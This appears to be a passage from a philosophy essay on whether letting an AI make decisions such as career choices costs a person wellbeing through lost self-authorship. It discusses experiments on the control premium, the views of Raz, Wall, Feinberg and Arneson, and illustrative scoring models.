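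A desire for control is hard to separate from distrust of AI in these experiments. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiating with one another could use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. Many preferred the adviser even though delegating offered gains, and some said this left them in full control. Others wanted nothing to do with the AI because they didn't trust bots. The paper presents the control premium as a suggestive, after-the-fact interpretation, and that caution is probably right.

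### What the price says about wellbeing

Economists often describe the control premium as the "intrinsic value" of choice. This is weaker than the claim that self-authorship is itself part of wellbeing, though the two sound alike. Bhattacharya (2020), in *When and why might choice in public services have intrinsic (dis)value?*, imagines two worlds. In one, parents choose their children's schools. In the other, an all-knowing planner predicts what every family would choose and allocates those places. Bhattacharya counts any respect in which the first world is better as intrinsic value. But if it is better only because parents enjoy visiting schools, a hedonist would say that choosing is a means to pleasure.

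Desire theorists can use the price most directly, because it measures what people want. On their view, the 18 people in Delaware who paid to keep control would have lost something by giving it up, the 45 who paid nothing would have lost nothing, and the 6 who paid to be rid of control would have gained. Some desire theorists require wants to be informed, and the London participants came close to meeting that standard because they knew how good each algorithm was. When the researchers asked them how often they had delegated wisely, they were about right on average, which suggests that many knew they were paying.

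A hedonist can say that the London participants were paying for the pleasure of choosing. *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, offers some support for this. Participants rated their satisfaction with their winnings and losses, and having a choice made them more satisfied with gains but made no difference to their satisfaction with losses. Yet the London participants paid at least as much for control over losses as for control over gains. The tasks were different, and DeCaro and colleagues asked about the money, not about whether choosing was fun. Choosing may have been more fun than delegating in London, where anyone who delegated watched the words "Advisor is choosing" on a screen for two seconds.

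A hedonist could also say that people were making a mistake. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest, much as Crisp does, that valuing choice is a habit that usually serves people well, but it would mislead them in a game with random winners. The 2012 results offer slight evidence of a mistake. People who saw their own estimates while choosing bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for those who saw only the questions. Being reminded of the odds may have corrected a mistake or embarrassed people out of a preference they still had, and the difference could also be chance. Owens and colleagues point out that money lost through overconfidence plainly leaves people worse off, but it's unclear how to regard money they give up because they prefer control.

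Perfectionists should be careful about reading the premium as a sign that people recognise a real good, because the choices in these experiments involved very little self-authorship. The Delaware participants took the quiz whichever way they bet, and a bet on themselves only tied their winnings to their own answer. In London, people paid to pick between two meaningless shapes. Raz's Man in the Pit makes choices like that all day without being autonomous. If people will give up £2.50 to control what amounts to a coin toss, they may just like being in control, so their willingness to pay for control over a career is weaker evidence that they have noticed something valuable about careers.

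### From a £10 prize to a career

If the Rotterdam job pays €60,000 a year, the figure of 8% to 15% implies that Lena would be willing to give up between €48,000 and €90,000 over ten years to pick her own job. But the Delaware participants gave up about a dollar on average, and if people pay a fixed sum for control, she would be willing to give up about a euro. We can't tell which calculation is right from an experiment in which every prize is $20. The premium also differed between experiments, at 3% to 6% of the prize in Delaware and 25% in London.

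Even the £10 in London was smaller than it looks, because the researchers paid each participant the average result of ten trials drawn at random from the 120. Giving up £2.50 on one trial therefore reduced expected pay by about two pence. Over the whole experiment, reluctance to delegate cost the average participant roughly 70 pence. In Delaware, people almost always chose the option with the higher expected pay once the odds differed by more than 20 percentage points, when keeping control would have cost them more than $4. Meemann's *On the economic value of decision rights* found that the intrinsic value people put on a decision depends on the size of the stake, the risk and whether they face gains or losses.

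It isn't clear whether people would pay a larger or smaller premium to choose their own career. A career matters more than a shape, so they might pay more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks an AI could do for them, and they were less willing to automate a task if they worried about losing personal fulfilment. However, they were only answering a questionnaire and didn't have to give anything up. Big decisions also bring more work, worry and regret, all of which Bhattacharya lists as ways choosing can make people feel worse. A father might gladly pay a surgeon to choose between two risky operations for his daughter, but refuse any sum to let someone else choose his wife.

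A study would come closer to measuring the value of choosing for oneself if people had to live with the decision. For example, an employer could send its trainees to one of two cities for two years. An AI would predict which city would satisfy each trainee more and which city she would pick herself. All the trainees would agree to take part, and a lottery would determine whether each trainee or the AI chose her city. The researchers would then compare only trainees for whom the two predictions named the same city. Nearly all of them would go to the city they would have chosen anyway, so the main difference between the groups would be who decided.

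After two years the researchers could compare the trainees' moods and life satisfaction, and ask what they would give up to make the next such decision themselves. Answers from people who have lived with a delegated decision would be better evidence than any number of trials with shapes, although these people may have got used to delegating. If the two groups felt equally good and neither would give up anything, a hedonist or a desire theorist could reasonably conclude that the trainees who delegated had lost nothing. Wall could still disagree, since people can lack an objective good without missing it.

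## How much the loss should weigh

If Wall is right, Lena lacks something that is good for her whether or not she misses it. But she also has a more satisfying decade than she would have had in Vienna, so we need to know which matters more. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people agree that autonomy is important, but it isn't obvious how much it should weigh when it conflicts with other things. Philosophers rarely put a number on this, but we will, because numbers make it easier to see what each way of weighing implies.

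Suppose Lena's satisfaction over the ten years is 78 out of 100 in Rotterdam, where the AI sent her, and would have been 70 in Vienna, which she would have chosen. Her authorship of the decision is 0.3 because the AI made it, and would have been 0.8 if she had made it. The satisfaction figures are invented, and the authorship scores are rough. In the formulas below, S is satisfaction, A is authorship and W is wellbeing.

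### Adding

The simplest rule is W = S + wA, where w is the number of points of satisfaction that full authorship is worth. Lena gains 8 points of satisfaction by delegating and loses half of w, so she breaks even when w is 16.

| Weight | She decides (Vienna) | The AI decides (Rotterdam) | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 10 | 78 | 81 | Rotterdam |
| w = 16 | 82.8 | 82.8 | Neither |
| w = 20 | 86 | 84 | Vienna |

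At all three weights she is worse off in one respect for having delegated, but only at 20 is she worse off overall.

Hooker comes close to this rule when he writes that a life contains more welfare to the extent that it contains pleasure, friendship, autonomy and the other goods on his list. He also thinks each good adds less to a person's welfare the more of it she has, so for him w would shrink as A grows. Adding fits how most people think about other goods. A close friend is worth having whether or not your job is going well, and perhaps the same is true of making your own decisions.

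If wellbeing is satisfaction plus w times authorship, a given amount of authorship adds as much to a disastrous life as to a good one. Varelius describes a divorced woman who drinks and who joked that at least she had brought about the disaster herself. She might have a satisfaction of 10 and an authorship of 0.9. If w is 20, her authorship adds 18 points, for a total of 28. A woman with a satisfaction of 25 and an authorship of 0.1 would total only 27. Few people would choose the first woman's life for a friend over the second's.

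### Multiplying

On another rule, authorship makes a life better by a percentage: W = S(1 + kA). If k is 0.25, full authorship makes a life 25% better. The woman in Varelius's example then gets only about 2 points for bringing about her own disaster, and the other woman scores much higher overall.

Lena would be equally well off in either job if k were just under 0.25. If k is 0.1, she is better off in Rotterdam (80.3 against 75.6), but at 0.5 she would have been better off in Vienna (98 against 89.7).

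This rule is close to Raz's view that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of something good. When S is zero, authorship adds nothing, and when S is negative, it makes the life worse, as Raz thinks it does when someone autonomously chooses something bad. Wall mentions a natural extension of Raz's view, on which autonomy is worth more when a person uses it for something more worthwhile. But neither would measure how good a life is by satisfaction alone. A contented gambler might report a satisfaction of 90, but Raz would not multiply the gambler's authorship by that number.

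On Raz's view, choosing Vienna could still have been worth something to Lena, even though it was the worse option. As Wall points out, a person can pursue something good without pursuing what is best. His example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks this decision could improve Gauguin's life even if it was wrong, all things considered. On the multiplying rule, Lena's authorship adds slightly less if she chooses Vienna than if she chooses Rotterdam herself. If k is 0.25, it adds 14 points in Vienna and 15.6 in Rotterdam.

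The rule gives a strange result for people whose lives go badly through no fault of their own. Suppose a man with a painful chronic illness has a satisfaction of 15 but can still decide where to live, who looks after him and when to stop treatment. If k is 0.25, raising his authorship from 0.3 to 0.8 adds less than 2 points, whereas the same increase adds almost 9 for a healthy man with a satisfaction of 70. An AI that followed the rule would therefore have less reason to leave decisions to the sick man than to the healthy one, although the few decisions he can still make may matter more to him. A defender could reply that S should measure how worthwhile his pursuits are, not how he feels. That may well be right, but then we can't use the rule to weigh authorship against satisfaction.

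### Having enough

Both rules imply that Lena loses something whenever she delegates. But if people only need to make enough of their important decisions, she may have lost nothing. Mills (2017), in *On the Limits of the Principle of Sufficient Autonomy*, lists several philosophers who defend some kind of minimum. Raz and Gerald Dworkin apply it to the range of options people have, and Ben Colburn to their capacities. Liam Shields thinks that justice requires everyone to have enough power to deliberate and enough decisions to make. Most of these views concern what people are owed, but a perfectionist could defend a similar minimum for wellbeing.

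A minimum level of authorship explains why people might pity the Claude Boy but not Lena, who has made plenty of important decisions. Authorship above the minimum could still have value. According to Mills, Shields claims only that our reasons to promote autonomy change once a person reaches the minimum. For example, the first ten important decisions a person makes herself might add 3 points each to her life, and later ones half a point each. If an AI could add 1 point by taking over any decision, a woman with twenty important decisions to make should make ten herself and hand over the rest.

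A minimum above which authorship adds nothing is harder to defend. Wall argues that we should ask what range of options is best for someone, not just what range is adequate. If Henry has an adequate range and we could add an option that would really interest him, Wall thinks anyone who cares about Henry's autonomy has a reason to add it. It is also hard to say where the minimum should be. If it is ten decisions out of twenty, an AI that takes over a particular decision would seriously harm a woman who makes exactly ten but would do no harm to one who makes eleven.

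We could avoid drawing a line by supposing that each decision adds a bit less than the one before. Shields objects to a view of this kind because it needs a measure of autonomy that is precise at every level, and he doubts there is one. Mills replies that if autonomy is part of welfare, we could measure it by what it contributes to welfare. That may help someone working out how to distribute autonomy fairly, but it doesn't help with Lena, because how much her authorship contributes to her welfare is what we are trying to find out.

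### Giving authorship priority

Feinberg's *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983) describes four ways to relate a person's autonomy to her own good. Her autonomy might matter only because it usually serves her good. It might always serve her good, because interfering always does more harm than it prevents. The two might matter independently, so we have to balance them case by case. Or autonomy might take priority, so that nobody may interfere with her for her own good, however much it would help her.

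Feinberg defends the priority of autonomy by comparing a person to a country. A foreign fishing boat in a country's waters and a squadron of fighter jets over its capital both infringe its sovereignty. The jets are a more serious infringement, but the country still doesn't have to put up with the boat just because that would be more convenient for somebody. Feinberg calls sovereignty "an all or nothing concept". As *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains, it therefore makes no difference if the harm is large and the coercion needed to prevent it is small. Feinberg thinks anyone who wants to allow seat-belt laws should draw the boundary of personal sovereignty around critical decisions, such as those about careers and marriage, instead of weighing small infringements against benefits.

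If authorship had absolute priority in wellbeing, a life with a satisfaction of 5 and an authorship of 0.80 would be better than one with a satisfaction of 95 and an authorship of 0.79, which is very hard to believe. But Feinberg's claim is about a person's rights, which he contrasts with her good. It also gives us no reason to think Lena has lost anything. He says that a state that grants home rule to a region keeps its full ultimate authority, because it can take the power back. Similarly, Lena could have kept the decision, and she can stop delegating whenever she likes.

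Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, thinks that the right to control one's own life isn't absolute. A seat-belt law restricts that control much less than a theocracy that dictates almost every important choice. When the restriction is very slight and the good at stake is enormous, Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right. He also suggests that Feinberg's view looks more plausible than it should because Feinberg thinks a person's good depends mostly on what she wants. If some lives are better than others regardless of what people want, letting someone ruin hers is more serious.

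Arneson adds that people differ widely in how well they choose, partly because of their genes and upbringing. How much they would gain by delegating therefore differs too. An AI gives Lena only 8 more points of satisfaction because she chooses fairly well, but it might give a much worse chooser 40. If authorship always came first, bad choosers would give up the most satisfaction.

### When there is no exact weight

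Perhaps nothing makes 16 a better weight than 15 or 17. Raz and Wall both think that some goods have no single correct ranking, and satisfaction and self-authorship may be two of them. Even so, some weights could be unreasonable. Suppose the reasonable values of w run from 10 to 25. Lena's two jobs tie at 16, which is within that range, so neither is better overall. If the AI had offered her 20 extra points of satisfaction, the jobs would tie at 40, and she would be better off with the AI at every reasonable weight. If it had offered 2, they would tie at 4, and she would be better off deciding for herself.

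As with the extra €500 earlier, making one job slightly better still leaves neither job better overall. If Rotterdam's satisfaction rises from 78 to 79, the tie moves to 18, which is still within the range.

Philosophers disagree about how the options compare in such cases. Raz thinks that no comparison holds between them. Ruth Chang thinks they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. John Broome thinks it is vague which is better, just as it is vague how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald. There may also be an exact weight that nobody knows. On any of these views, Lena can't look up the right answer.

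A range of weights can lead her into a bad series of choices. Suppose she turns down Rotterdam and takes the job in Vienna she picked herself. Soon afterwards she lets the AI move her to Hamburg, where her satisfaction will be 76 and her authorship of the decision 0.3. Vienna and Hamburg tie at a weight of 12, so each step is reasonable on its own. But Hamburg gives her as little authorship as Rotterdam and 2 points less satisfaction, so she ends up with a worse job than the one she turned down. Raz could answer that she gave herself reasons to stay in Vienna by choosing it. This would help if she had committed to Vienna, but people often haven't committed to a job they took last month.

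### Why single decisions mislead

So far we have weighed one decision, but Lena will use the AI again. Suppose, in another invented example, that she has 20 major decisions to make over her life, all equally important, and that the AI would add 1 point to her life by making any of them. Suppose also that authorship is worth 20 times the square root of the share of decisions she keeps. The square root means that each decision she keeps adds less than the one before. (The points here measure a whole life, so they aren't comparable with the 8 points in the job example.)

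| Decisions delegated | Gained by delegating | Value of authorship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 17.3 | 22.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 24.1 |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 19 | 19 | 4.5 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The first decision she delegates loses her about 0.5 of a point but gains her more than that. Her total is highest when she delegates 15, which leaves her 5 points better off than if she had delegated none. Each decision after that loses her more than it gains, and the last one loses her about 4.5 points. If she delegates everything, she is no better off than when she started.

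She can get there without making an obvious mistake. If she considers each decision separately and assumes she will make all the others herself, she will delegate every time, because the loss always looks like 0.5. To avoid this, she has to keep track of how much she has already delegated. Someone can drink too much wine every evening in the same way, because one more glass makes little difference.

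How many decisions Lena should delegate depends heavily on the weight given to authorship. If we double its value to 40 times the square root, delegating even the first decision loses slightly more than 1 point, and she should delegate nothing. If each decision is worth exactly 1 point however many she keeps, it makes no difference how many she delegates. The table shows that a loss too small to matter once can be large if she accepts it every time, but it doesn't show that people should delegate three quarters of their decisions.

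In real life the decisions wouldn't be equal, so it would matter which ones she kept. An AI can't improve on her choice when the options are incommensurable, so she loses nothing by making those choices herself. If 5 of the 20 decisions are like that, they are the obvious ones to keep.

### Four cases

Lena's AI moves her pension savings to a fund that will pay her €100 a month more than the one she would have picked. She should let it. The choice of fund shapes her life so little that making it herself is worth almost nothing, and she saves a weekend of reading about fees. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) observes that many people would rather not make choices about their retirement plans and might pay someone they trust a considerable amount to make them. He thinks that whether to choose or delegate depends largely on how burdensome it is to decide and how bad mistakes would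 be. That seems right about pensions. When the choice is about a career, anyone who thinks self-authorship is part of wellbeing must also weigh its loss.

**Lena's job.** On the adding rule, Lena is worse off overall only if w is above 16, which would mean that making this one decision herself is worth more to her than the whole difference between a decade at 70 and a decade at 78. That seems too much for someone who has made so many other decisions. So she is probably better off overall, though slightly worse off in one respect if self-authorship is part of wellbeing. The verdict would be less clear if she had spent years preparing for exactly the research Vienna offered.

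She could usually do even better by asking for advice. Her authorship of a well-advised decision would have been 0.9. With w at 10, she would have had 87 points if she then picked Rotterdam and 79 if she picked Vienna, compared with 81 when she delegated. So asking for advice is better if the chance that it will persuade her is more than one in four. People have to trade authorship for satisfaction only when they wouldn't follow good advice, or when they don't have the time or energy to think about it.

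Now suppose the AI makes every major decision in Lena's life. Her satisfaction rises from 70 to 85, and her authorship falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The two lives tie when w is about 21. That is higher than 16, but w should also be much higher here, because it now measures the value of authorship over a whole life instead of in one decision. Her authorship also falls below any plausible minimum. If self-authorship is part of wellbeing at all, she is probably worse off overall.

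Arneson might disagree. He thinks a lucky person can achieve valuable things and lead a great life without ever making a calm, informed and carefully considered choice. But such a person may still run her own life, impulsively and well. Arneson also says that a life isn't good if others order the person about and make her live as they choose. Lena asked the AI to run her life, so it isn't ordering her about, and her case falls somewhere in between.

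The verdict can change for someone who chooses very badly. If a man's own decisions would leave him with a satisfaction of 20 and the AI's would give him 85, authorship would have to be worth about 93 points to outweigh the difference. He would be better off overall with the AI, though the loss of authorship would still be bad for him.

Tomas lies awake for months before every important decision and regrets it for years afterwards. His satisfaction is 45 if he chooses his own job and 75 if the AI does. If his authorship scores are the same as Lena's, the two options tie when authorship has a weight of 60. That is far above any weight we have considered, so he should delegate. Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, argues that making people choose when they don't want to can greatly reduce their welfare and badly compromise their autonomy. He compares the burden of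 choosing to a tax, and Tomas's burden is very heavy.

Tomas may also lose less authorship than Lena. If he would have taken the first job he could find just to end the agony, his own decision might score only 0.5, because he would be choosing only to escape, like Raz's Hounded Woman. Still, if a few months of therapy would let him choose without dread, he should compare the AI's choice with the one he would make then, and delegating might no longer be the better option.

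### Counting twice and changing the scale

We have already counted Tomas's sleepless nights in his satisfaction, so we should reduce his authorship score only if his dread of choosing affects how he chooses.

The same mistake can reverse the verdict on Lena. Suppose she rates her life at 78, and explains that she would have said 81 but took off 3 points because she didn't choose the job herself. If w is 20, the adding rule gives her 84 in Rotterdam and 86 in Vienna, so she seems worse off overall in Rotterdam. But this counts the missing choice twice, once in her own rating and once through w. If we start from 81, Rotterdam gets 87 and she is better off there. If regret had instead made her feel 3 points worse, a defender of objective goods could count both the regret and the missing choice, since they are different losses.

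Sometimes there really are two losses. Wall suggests that people may have an interest in being respected. If so, someone who wrongfully takes away their options would harm them twice, by leaving them with fewer options and by treating them with disrespect. Lena asked the AI to decide, so her case involves only one loss.

The choice of scale can also decide the answer by accident. If satisfaction runs from 0 to 100 and w is 10, Lena is better off in Rotterdam. If we measure satisfaction from 0 to 10 but leave w at 10, Vienna wins by 15 to 10.8, although neither life has changed. To keep the comparison the same, we should have reduced w to 1 when we changed the scale.

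When we multiply, the result depends on where the satisfaction scale starts, and reducing the weight doesn't fix that. If k is 0.2, Rotterdam comes out ahead by 82.7 to 81.2. But if a researcher measures satisfaction on a scale from 100 to 200, Rotterdam's satisfaction score becomes 178 and Vienna's becomes 170, and Vienna comes out ahead by 197.2 to 188.7. Adding isn't affected, because both lives gain the same 100 points. Anyone who multiplies therefore has to say what zero means, for instance a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

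The authorship scores also depend on our choices. With w at 20 and the alternative scores of 0.75 and about 0.38, Rotterdam wins by half a point, whereas Vienna had won by 2. We shouldn't put much trust in a verdict that changes so easily. We can trust the verdicts on the pension fund and Tomas much more, because the gains there are so much larger than the losses.

### Why the loss doesn't justify forcing her

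Suppose w really is 20, so delegating leaves Lena 2 points worse off overall. Her sister, who has read the literature, changes the password to the AI so that Lena has to choose for herself. Nothing we have said justifies this, because the calculation is only about how well Lena's life goes. Whether anyone may interfere with it is a separate question.

*Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* argues that making people choose is often paternalistic, even though it sounds like the opposite. Some people have chosen not to choose, and anyone who makes them choose for their own good overrides that decision. Feinberg would object to the sister for this reason even if she were right about Lena's wellbeing. Arneson, who is much friendlier to paternalism, allows interference when it does a great deal of good and takes away little of the person's control, but two points on an invented scale are hardly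 a great deal of good.

Lena's sister may not even do her any good by forcing her to decide for herself. Lena's own decision scored 0.8 on the assumption that nobody forced her to make it. If her sister forces her, she may resent it, choose carelessly and enjoy the job less. She might be grateful at 41, but the interference would be just as paternalistic. Arneson gives the example of young people who knowingly start smoking because it suits their self-image and will probably regret it when they are older. On Feinberg's view, the decision belongs to the person making it now, and her older self's preferences don't entitle anyone to stop her.

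Others may intervene in milder ways. Feinberg allows people to interfere when a choice isn't voluntary enough, and Arneson explains that the standard for voluntariness gets stricter as the possible harm gets larger and harder to reverse. If Lena handed over her career while drunk, or believed the AI was predicting her salary when it was predicting her satisfaction, her sister could reasonably stop her until she sobered up or learned the truth. An AI could also ask Lena to choose and let her decline. Sunstein thinks this kind of paternalism is often attractive because people who don't want to choose can opt out.

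Wall distinguishes an interest in having an option from a claim to it. His family farmer has an interest in being able to go on farming, but he has a claim to it only if his interest is weighty enough to justify imposing duties on other people. Similarly, Lena's interest in making her own decisions might give her a claim to have employers deal with people who don't use an AI, if this would burden them little. Such a claim would protect her ability to choose without obliging her to use it.

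The hardest case is someone who wants to delegate his decisions permanently. Mill thought that a person who sells himself into slavery gives up his liberty for good, and that society may refuse to enforce the contract. Suppose the Claude Boy signs an agreement at seventeen to follow the AI's instructions until he dies. A court could refuse to enforce it when he is forty without forcing him to make his own decisions, because he could still follow the AI if he wanted to.
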